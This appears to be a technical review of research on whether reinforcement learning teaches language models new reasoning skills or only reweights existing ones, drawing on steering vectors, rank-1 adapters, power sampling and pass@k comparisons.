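
A single steering direction computed without training works much better in models that have already learned to reason. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, which let users switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. Liu and Honavar subtracted the average activation with reasoning off from the average with it on, then added the difference at layer 20 with reasoning off. On 120 competition problems, this recovered 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain that the best further training had achieved in that mode.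 They call the starting checkpoints "base" models, but these had been through reasoning training before release, so the result is not evidence about untrained models.

### Vectors trained by reward

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning. It used one vector per layer, added to the activations at the end of that layer at every token. As in ordinary reasoning RL, the model received a reward for each right answer in the required box, but the updates changed only the vectors.

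Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so this trains 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's 8 billion weights.

The researchers compared the vectors with full training, where the same procedure can change every weight. Three of the four models were base models and one was instruction-tuned. Training and testing used the same benchmark family. The scores below are average accuracy in percent over eight attempts per problem.

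| Model | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, vectors | GSM8K, full training | MATH500, untrained | MATH500, vectors | MATH500, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

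The vectors recover between 80% and 116% of the gap between the base model and full training. Sinii and colleagues attribute the cases where the vectors beat full training to the small number of trained values, which may prevent overfitting.

However, the untrained scores make both methods look better than they are. Llama-3.1-8B gets 1.1% on GSM8K here, whereas Luo and colleagues measured 17.9% for the same model with greedy decoding and a bare question. The checker accepts only boxed answers, which a base model seldom writes unasked, so part of the measured gain probably comes from learning to format the answer. Full training is also a weak target in some cases. It brought Llama-3.1-8B to 27.4% on MATH500, below the instruction-tuned version's score before any of this training.

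Later experiments used a larger training set, DeepScaleR, and averaged scores over six mathematics tests, several of them much harder. *Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues on the published version, reports that Qwen2.5-14B rose from 26.1% to 42.3% with vectors and to 41.3% with full training. Llama-3.1-8B again lagged, scoring 3.9% untrained, 9.1% with vectors and 11.5% with full training.

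### What the trained vectors do

To interpret the vectors, Sinii and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K. This method compares a direction inside the network with the output direction of each token in the vocabulary. A language model then sorted the closest tokens into topics. At layer 2, these tokens were programming terms and names of people and places. At layer 17, they were words about correctness and checking, and at layer 30, they were connectives such as "because" and "therefore". The researchers interpreted this as a sequence in which the middle layers verify steps and the last layers connect the parts of the argument.

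That reading is doubtful. The logit lens ignores how later layers change the signal, as the paper acknowledges, and a language model asked for topics will usually name some, whether or not they are meaningful. Ward, Lin and colleagues' vector was effective even though its closest tokens had no apparent connection to backtracking.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, is more convincing because it includes an experiment that changes the answer text directly. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained one vector at a time, each at a single layer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed about half the accuracy gap between the untrained and fully trained models. It mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Putting "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the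 vector's gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured first word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

Chain-of-thought decoding searches for a good opening, whereas here reinforcement learning found one and stored it as a direction.

Vectors in the middle of the network affect more than the opening of a response. With sampling at temperature 1, a single vector at layer 14 (3,584 numbers) raised the average from 14.3% to 40.0%, compared with 42.9% for vectors at all 28 layers and 43.8% for full training. Greedy decoding alone raised the untrained model to 24.8%, more than a third of the way to full training, so part of the gain from any of this training comes from reducing randomness. With greedy decoding, several single vectors each matched the full set.

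The researchers also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Most other transfers kept a smaller share of the gain, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. The useful directions evidently still work after some kinds of fine-tuning but not others.

### Training the vectors without an answer key

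Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, trained steering vectors without a checker. For each problem, the model writes 32 to 64 traces, and a trace earns +1 if its final answer is the most common one and −1 otherwise. GRPO uses these rewards to train one vector in each of the model's 28 layers, 100,352 parameters in total, for 200 steps. This sharpens the model's distribution over answers instead of over single traces.

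Training used the 500 problems of MATH500, which is also the test set. This is defensible when the reward doesn't depend on the correct answers, but the comparison runs that used correct answers were trained with the test's answer key. Scores are percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Majority vote, no training | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Vectors, rewarded for the majority answer | 76.7 | 79.5 |
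| Vectors, rewarded for the correct answer | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Full training, rewarded for the majority answer | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Full training, rewarded for the correct answer | 87.9 | 85.1 |

Training the vectors with correct answers made no clear difference, since the gaps of one to two points are about the size of the variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a plain vote over dozens of traces from the untrained model reached 73.4%, so the vectors mainly let a single trace do as well as that vote. Full training with correct answers is 11 points ahead on that model, though some of that lead may come from memorised answers, which nobody measured.

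Vakada and colleagues also tested the vectors on 4,500 other MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is a fairer estimate of the gain than the MATH500 scores. The vectors clearly captured something general about answering such questions.

### Rank-1 adapters

A steering vector gives the same push at every token. A rank-1 adapter is the next step up, because its push depends on the text. For a weight matrix W and input x, it replaces W·x with

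W·x + b·(a·x)

where a and b are trained vectors. The product a·x is one number, which measures how far the input lies along a, and it sets how strongly the adapter adds b. LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning with few parameters, uses adapters of this kind, often with a higher rank, meaning several such pairs.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fitted 448 of these adapters to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, seven in each of 64 layers. They report that the adapters recover 73% to 90% of the gain from training every weight:

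| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 adapters | Full training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Three features of the experiment affect what one can conclude from it. The starting model was instruction-tuned and already strong. The training was distillation on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, with no reward, so the result is not direct evidence about reasoning RL. The adapters hold up to about 0.03% of the model's parameters, somewhat under 10 million numbers, roughly seventy times as many as in the Llama vectors. On AIME, the 73% is 8 problems out of a gap of 11.

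Some of the adapters are easy to interpret. One responds almost only to the token "Wait". Ward, Riechers and Shai tried using the adapters' directions as fixed steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive. They saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then backtracked a great deal. The adapters' dependence on the text may be essential to how they work.

The result is also in some tension with the hybrid experiments, in which steering recovered little of what distillation had added. Here a very small change captures distillation's gain, once that change is trained and can respond to the text. So when a steering vector fails to reproduce a gain, the gain may still require only a small change.

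### Can a tiny change hold a new skill?

Sinii and colleagues (2025) argue that a vector of this size has no room for a new skill, so if training only the vectors matches full training, the skill must have been in the base model. The argument depends on what they call a "working assumption" that a steering vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones. The abstract of the published version drops this conclusion and instead claims an upper bound on how many parameters the gain requires.

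The retreat was sensible, because the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to what they can do. At 16 bits each, 131,072 parameters take up about 262 kilobytes, as much as the plain text of a short novel. Training surely uses only a fraction of that capacity, but a lack of capacity can't be what rules out a new skill.

Where the trained numbers act in the model matters more than how many there are. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trains one fixed adjustment to the score of each token in the vocabulary, again with a reward for accuracy. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so this method has almost as many trained numbers as the vectors. The gains were small, and the adjustments mostly affected layout, how solutions began and when they stopped. Vakada and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter with 100,352 trained numbers scored 69.3%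 on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, 7.4 points below the vectors, although the two were nearly level on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also trained nine vectors of identical size at different layers. Final accuracy closely followed how much of the full training gradient each vector could pick up (rank correlation 0.92).

Training small vectors on something the model certainly lacks would directly test whether they can add new content. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) comes close to this with image and video generators. It found that vectors could match gains from reinforcement learning, then compared them with adapters that had taught the generators the faces of six fictional people, which no pretraining data can have contained. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the adapters' gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size did better. The shortfall supports the argument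 that vectors only bring out what a model already has, since they did worse where the content was new. But recovering that much of the gain suggests that a fixed shift can carry some new content.

The informal post *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes training about 295,000 parameters in Qwen3-8B on roughly a million examples, so that the model could answer questions about activations inserted into its input. The post reports results far better than its author expected from so few parameters. Nothing in ordinary text resembles this task, and sampling from the original model would hardly produce the skill.

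Both cases suggest that a small vector can produce something new by recombining what the frozen layers can already do. A new face is a new combination of features that the generator can already draw. Ward, Lin and colleagues' result suggests that fine-tuning can also produce a new behaviour by connecting an existing representation to it, and this connection might take few parameters.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. As with the hybrid's vectors, a fixed direction can't hold the solution to an unseen problem, so the frozen weights must do the algebra and arithmetic, which they learned in pretraining. This is good evidence that reasoning RL, at least in these short runs on mathematics, did not have to teach the model how to carry out individual steps. We can't tell from the number of trained parameters whether a practical number of samples from the untrained model would already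 contain the full solutions.

These vectors still required training. They came from the same loop as full reasoning RL, with a reward for every trace. In the follow-up by Sinii and colleagues, each update used 16 solutions to each of 128 problems, or 2,048 traces. Vakada and colleagues' runs took about 5 hours on one GPU, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for full training. The team also stored the vectors as ordinary bias terms in each layer, so the result is a new set of weights that differs from the old one in 100,352 places. A high gap recovered here measures how compactly one can store what the model learned from the reward. Power sampling and chain-of-thought decoding use no such reward.

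## What a match shows about reweighting and new learning

Several methods have enabled a base model to match a model trained by reasoning RL on at least one test. A natural conclusion is that the training only made good traces more frequent. *Power-SMC* describes a trained model this way, as concentrating on likely traces that "already had nonzero probability" under the base model.

A match shows what a sampler did with the base model. Using it to explain what training did to that model also requires assuming that the base model writes the trained model's solutions often enough for someone to sample them, that the two models solve the same problems in similar ways, and that the trained model is a fair example of what reinforcement learning can achieve.

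### How rare is too rare?

A base model gives some probability to nearly every trace, so any trained model is formally a reweighting of it. A trace's nonzero probability under the base model therefore doesn't show whether training taught the model anything new. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the argument that reinforcement learning "never introduces token choices outside the base model's existing distribution" and so cannot extend what a model can do. The same argument would wrongly imply that distillation, or training on any text, cannot do so either.

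The claim becomes testable once it includes a sampling budget. If a base model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts. That is 69 attempts at p = 0.01 and about 690,000 at p = one in a million. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a small Qwen3 base model averaged 3,248 tokens per answer on AIME problems. At that length, 690,000 attempts come to more than two billion tokens per problem, and someone still has to pick out the correct answer.

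*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) shows with a calculation that pass@k mostly reflects changes in success rates near 1/k. Suppose training multiplies every success rate by 1.2. For a problem the model solved half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512 was already 100%. For a problem with a success rate of 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. If a base model and its trained version tie at k = 256, they solve about equally many problems within 256 attempts, but the tie gives almost no information about solutions that turn up once in a million attempts.

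### The model that sets the target

The gap recovered also depends on which trained model stands at the other end of the gap. Four studies have measured the base model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, with four different starting scores:

| Study | Decoding of the base model | Base model | Best method without training the base model | Model trained with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | temperature 0.6 | 34.5% | – | 74.4% |
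| Talwar and colleagues | ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 70.6% (Power-SMC) | – |
| Karan and Du | ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 70.6% (power sampling) | 74.0% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | greedy | 63.9% | 75.7% (hybrid) | 87.6% |

Power sampling recovers 86% of the gap in Karan and Du's own comparison. If the target were instead the 87.6% of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the trained model in the last row, the same 70.6% would recover 55% of the gap. If the gap were also measured from the greedy score of 63.9%, it would recover 28%. The hybrid recovers only half of the gap to Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, but its 75.7% is higher than the score of Karan and Du's GRPO model, so it would have outperformed reinforcement learning in their comparison.

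These ratios across studies are rough because the studies graded answers differently. Venhoff and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other studies used other graders. A strict grading program tends to lower untrained models' scores most, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to put its answer where the program checks for it. The score from Yue and colleagues is the lowest in the table although a temperature of 0.6 should have helped, so prompts and graders evidently matter as much as decoding. Still, grading alone probably can't explain the 13.6-point gap between Karan and Du's GRPO model and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. The GRPO model learned only from the MATH training problems, whereas the Open-Reasoner-Zero project aimed to scale up reinforcement learning on base models.

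Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing several explanations of the gain with the same models, prompt and grader. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems. On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18%, 19% and 27% of the models' respective gains. These figures are low partly because they sampled the base models at a temperature of 0.6, so the starting scores already included much of what low temperature adds.

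On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling did not reliably recover any of the trained model's advantage. With Qwen3-4B-Base it scored 9.6% and 13.8%, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for greedy decoding and about 23% on both for the trained model. The share of traces that stopped without an answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a sampler that favours likely text may have trouble escaping a loop. The test may also have put the sampler at a slight disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten steps per block but raised the length limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. If the blocks grew to fill that limit, the sampler made far fewer revisions per token than in the original experiments.

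### Equal scores, different solutions

Two models that each solve 375 of 500 problems may have as few as 250 solved problems in common, or all 375. Their average scores are the same either way, and Karan and Du's comparison with GRPO consists mainly of averages.

Where researchers have compared which problems each model solves, the RL-trained model mostly solves problems that its starting model can also solve. Yue and colleagues gave a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and its GRPO-trained version up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems of 2024. The base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, an instruction-tuned model solved all but one of the 20 that its RL-trained version solved. Power sampling also seems to add few new problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on MATH500, eight power-sampled traces per problem from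 Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 problems, and eight ordinary traces solved 408. Only two of the 400 were not also solved by ordinary sampling. Power sampling's higher single-trace score came from solving the same problems more consistently.

Two models can also solve the same problem by different means. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues had GPT-4o label behaviours and errors in 15,282 traces from reasoning and instruction-tuned models. On MATH500, the reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of the traces that contained an error, compared with 17.8% for the instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, the reasoning models made logical errors more often (51.1% of traces against 41.4%) but recovered from errors more than twice as often. When a trace contained no error, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

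A reasoning model's advantage often comes from repairing its mistakes. A sampler that favours text to which the base model assigns high probability presumably works more by avoiding mistakes. The two could score the same on moderately difficult problems, but their scores would differ on harder ones, where almost every trace contains a mistake. This may be part of what happened on AIME.

The behaviours that training makes most common are not the ones that best predict success. Self-correction, testing hypotheses and admitting uncertainty all become several times more frequent. But language models' answers that admitted uncertainty were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that did not, and testing hypotheses made a difference of one point. One of the strongest predictors was confidence that matched the strength of the argument, which reasoning models showed no more often than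 other models. Answers with such confidence were right 99.6% of the time, and answers without it 20.0%. This gap is suspiciously large because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, so its judgment of whether confidence was justified may partly reflect whether the answer was right. The evidence on self-correction is less doubtful. It made a difference of only 12 points overall, but among traces that already contained an error, those with self-correction recovered 39 points more often.

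Zhang and colleagues' attempt to give a base model the visible habits of a reasoning model by rule gives reason to doubt that those habits are the source of the reasoning model's ability. The trained Qwen3-4B used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer to AIME problems, while the base model used it 0.3 times. When a program forced "Wait" after a formula wherever the base model was about to start a new heading, accuracy over 120 AIME problems fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing the word into a trace that was going well apparently did more harm than good. A learned rule might do better than this crude one, but the result fits the finding from the hybrid model that the timing of a behaviour matters.

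### The evidence for reweighting

The best-known evidence is the pass@k study by Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models won at small k, and the base models caught up or moved ahead when k reached the tens or hundreds. In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and measured it at three points in training:

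| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
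| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Even on the problems it trained on, the model became four times as accurate in a single attempt and slightly worse over 256 attempts. This would be expected if training moved probability onto solutions the model already had and dropped some of the rare ones. Yue and colleagues' results at large k are more mixed than their statement that base models consistently surpass trained ones. After 150 steps, the GRPO model and the models they trained with five other algorithms all beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, by between one and six problems out of 500. The base model's advantage is clearer on Minerva, where a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

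Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this kind of measurement. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit it at least once in 1,024 attempts with a probability of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because they looked guessable, and read the traces on the hardest that remained. On seven of those, the base model was right at least once but less than 5% of the time. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. On the hardest GSM8K problems, 24 of 25 had one. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing does not account for most of the base model's score.

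Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. However, they checked only two problems and averaged over each whole trace, which can hide a few improbable tokens.

Later studies mostly show the same pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 512 attempts per AIME problem, the trained Qwen3-4B led its base model by 8 to 10 points up to k = 64 and by 4.6 points at k = 128. At k = 256, both had solved about 61% of the problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines the 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training. The base model had failed them with greedy decoding, but it was right 23.5% of the time when it sampled its answers.

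A trained model that only ties its base model at large k may still have learned something, because training could add some solutions and lose others. Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this with a decoder they call RL-Replace. The base model samples the trace, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differ, the decoder uses the trained model's token instead. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Unlike in the similar experiment by Shen and colleagues, the two models were the same size, and reinforcement learning had produced one directly from the other. RL-Replace also solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, six points more than the trained model alone. Its lead over the base model was about the same size, but uncertain enough that it could be zero. The trained model's token choices seem to be more useful than its own pass@k shows,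 perhaps because the model on its own has become too repetitive.

In RL-Replace, starting the base model's answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the AIME gain. Later replacements added 5.2 points to accuracy, more than half of the gain. Writing the base model's own most likely token at the same positions gave less than a third of that benefit. In the study by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, starting with "Alright" had brought a larger Qwen3 base model level with its RL-trained version on MATH500.

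In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, the program made about 240 replacements per answer. Three quarters of them were ordinary differences in wording, and nobody has yet identified the few that mattered.

### Bad rewards, one example and remembered problems

Some of the strangest results come from changing the reward. Talwar and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues improved a model's mathematics with rewards that were barely, or even negatively, related to correctness, and that Wang and colleagues obtained most of the usual gain by training on a single problem. Other researchers rewarded a model only for its own confidence and matched ordinary training on the same kind of problem.

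Training on one problem can't teach a model the geometry, algebra and number theory it needs for a varied test, and training with a wrong reward can't teach it which arguments are valid. The model in these runs must therefore have already had most of what it needed, so the runs support the reweighting explanation more directly than a match in scores does.

It is less obvious why a bad reward helps at all, but a plausible reason is that GRPO itself tends to sharpen a model's output distribution. He et al. found that GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct answers that were already likely and neglected rare ones, which they call rank bias. If it treats incorrect answers the same way, even a random reward would push a model towards its most likely traces. That would help on any test where likelier traces tend to be right, such as MATH500.

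The results of these experiments therefore depend on the model and the test as much as on reinforcement learning. When a model's starting score is weak, almost any intervention can produce a large gain, for example by teaching the model to box its answers. Much of the evidence in this area comes from Qwen2.5 on MATH500, which has both a weak starting score and a large gain that is easy to produce.

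A match may also occur because the model has seen the problems before. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, so its pretraining text could easily have included many of them along with their solutions. This contamination would bias the evidence towards reweighting, because a memorised solution counts as an ability the base model already had. A memorised solution also tends to be a high-probability trace, so sharpening would recover it easily, and a match would then show that the base model remembers the answer. Removing test problems from the reinforcement-learning data, as Zhang and colleagues did for the AIME papers of 2022 and 2023, does not remove them from the pretraining data.

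The best protection against contamination is to use problems that are newer than the model. Zhou and colleagues found that the Metropolis–Hastings sampler took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to only 9.5% on the 2026 AIME papers, compared with about 75% on MATH500. AIME is much harder than MATH500, so the drop can't be attributed to memorization alone. Contamination also doesn't explain everything. On MATH500, Zhang and colleagues saw the largest gain from power sampling in Llama-3.2-3B, a model from a different family, though its developers could have collected the same problems.

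### The evidence for new learning

He et al. worked on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so a proof can't pass by a lucky guess. They started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on proofs and trained it on 9,600 theorems. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate for up to 16 attempts, but with many more, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the one it started from. They found the reason by ranking the 32 attempts at each theorem by probability. GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs, which are the ones that matter when the model gets many attempts.

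They then changed the reward so that a rare correct proof earned more than a common one. The likeliest attempt in a group earned about 0.75 if correct and the least likely about 1, while wrong proofs still earned nothing. They also took two optimisation steps per batch instead of one. GRPO limits how far one update can raise a trace's probability, so once the likely proofs reach that limit, the second step acts on the unlikely ones. The new version solved more theorems than ordinary GRPO when given many attempts at each, but slightly fewer when given only one or two. During training, with 32 attempts per theorem, the unchanged starting model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 and the best new version solved 8,065.

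By the budget-based definition, this is some new learning, since the model solved theorems that it would otherwise have missed with the same number of attempts. The gain is modest, under four percentage points, and an earlier search that used a great deal of compute had already found proofs for most of the training theorems. The experiment does show that the loss at large k is partly due to GRPO and not to reinforcement learning in general. *CoRPO* (2025) cites a similar result, in which penalising wrong traces without rewarding right ones improved scores at every k, whereas rewarding only right traces made a model's answers less varied.

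Another argument for new learning is that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a solution takes ten decisions, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would write a complete solution about 6 times in a million, and would need some 117,000 attempts for an even chance of producing one. If training raised its accuracy on each decision to 90%, the model would solve the problem 35% of the time. Training would only have reweighted individual decisions that the base model could already make, but the result would be a full solution that no practical amount of sampling would have found. *Primitives and Paths* therefore uses pass@k to measure support for full solutions only, and warns against treating it as a measure of everything a base model can support.

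With 16 attempts per problem, a training run would almost never produce a correct ten-decision solution, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of 16 failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* identifies this as the central weakness of the standard method, because problems at the edge of a model's ability give no signal. Starting with easier problems is a way around this. In the hypothetical case, the model would solve a two-decision problem 9% of the time, and 16 attempts would include a success more often than not. If practice on short problems raised the success rate of each decision to 60%, the model would solve the ten-decision problem 0.6% of the time, which is often enough for training to work. Whether gains on short problems transfer so neatly to long ones is an empirical question.

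A third line of evidence comes from long training runs. According to the survey of reward modelling, some researchers think a model can discover solutions that its base lacked, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* takes a milder view, that short runs mainly teach a layout that brings out existing ability, while sustained runs can add modest but real improvements in models that have room to improve. The broadest study of reinforcement learning on models that write long traces is also the most direct check on these claims.

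### Longer traces, larger models and tools

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL-trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with the models they started from. The starting models already wrote long reasoning traces, so the study measures what further reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model. Yang drew eight traces per problem under several length limits and divided each gain into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the gain from problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse cases.

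Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the starting models often ran out of tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score. Raising the limit had much the same effect as training. On problems where the RL-trained models had done better under the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability, about 3 points on physics problems. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

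One of the twenty was ProRL v2, from the work on prolonged training. On physics, at the length limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing its answers. That weakens the case that long training extends what a model can do, although the claim was about unfamiliar kinds of task, and language models are already familiar with physics and competition mathematics.

Yang also ran a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved before training. Yang tried five ways of supplying the description of the physical situation that the model's own attempts lacked. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it carried over to new problems better than plain reinforcement learning did. A problem's success rate rose only after the model had sampled at least one correct answer to it.

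This is fairly strong evidence that further reinforcement learning on open reasoning models rarely adds solutions. It is weaker evidence about the step from a base model to a reasoning model. As Yang notes, distillation had already widened the range of the starting models, so they may already have had some of what reinforcement learning could have added. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above its base model at every k, unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning. The gains in Yang's study are also much smaller, at three points of reliability compared with the 62-point gain that DeepSeek reported for its own base model on AIME.

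Venhoff and colleagues limited every model to 2,048 tokens in their matching experiments. When Yang set a limit of about that size, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished 65% of its traces, while the model it was trained from finished 98%. A limit that cuts off the trained model lowers the score that other methods have to match, which makes it easier for them to come close.

No sampler has yet matched reinforcement learning on long traces. The closest attempts are the AIME experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the trained model averaged 6,504 tokens per answer and power sampling gave no reliable improvement. The steering studies used models with at most 32 billion weights. Neither the steering nor the sampling studies tried to reproduce DeepSeek's gain on the base model that DeepSeek used.

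None of them gave the model a tool either, and the methods are harder to apply when a model has one. When a model searches the web or runs a program, part of the trace is text that it didn't write, so sequence likelihood no longer covers the whole trace. A sampler that cuts a trace at a random point and rewrites the rest would have to repeat every search and program run after the cut, dozens of times per answer, and some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone. Reinforcement learning with tools also exposes a model to information from outside its pretraining, which Yue and colleagues name as a promising way to get past the limits they found. New learning seems most likely in this setting, but so far it is also where there is the least evidence about whether a base model could keep up.
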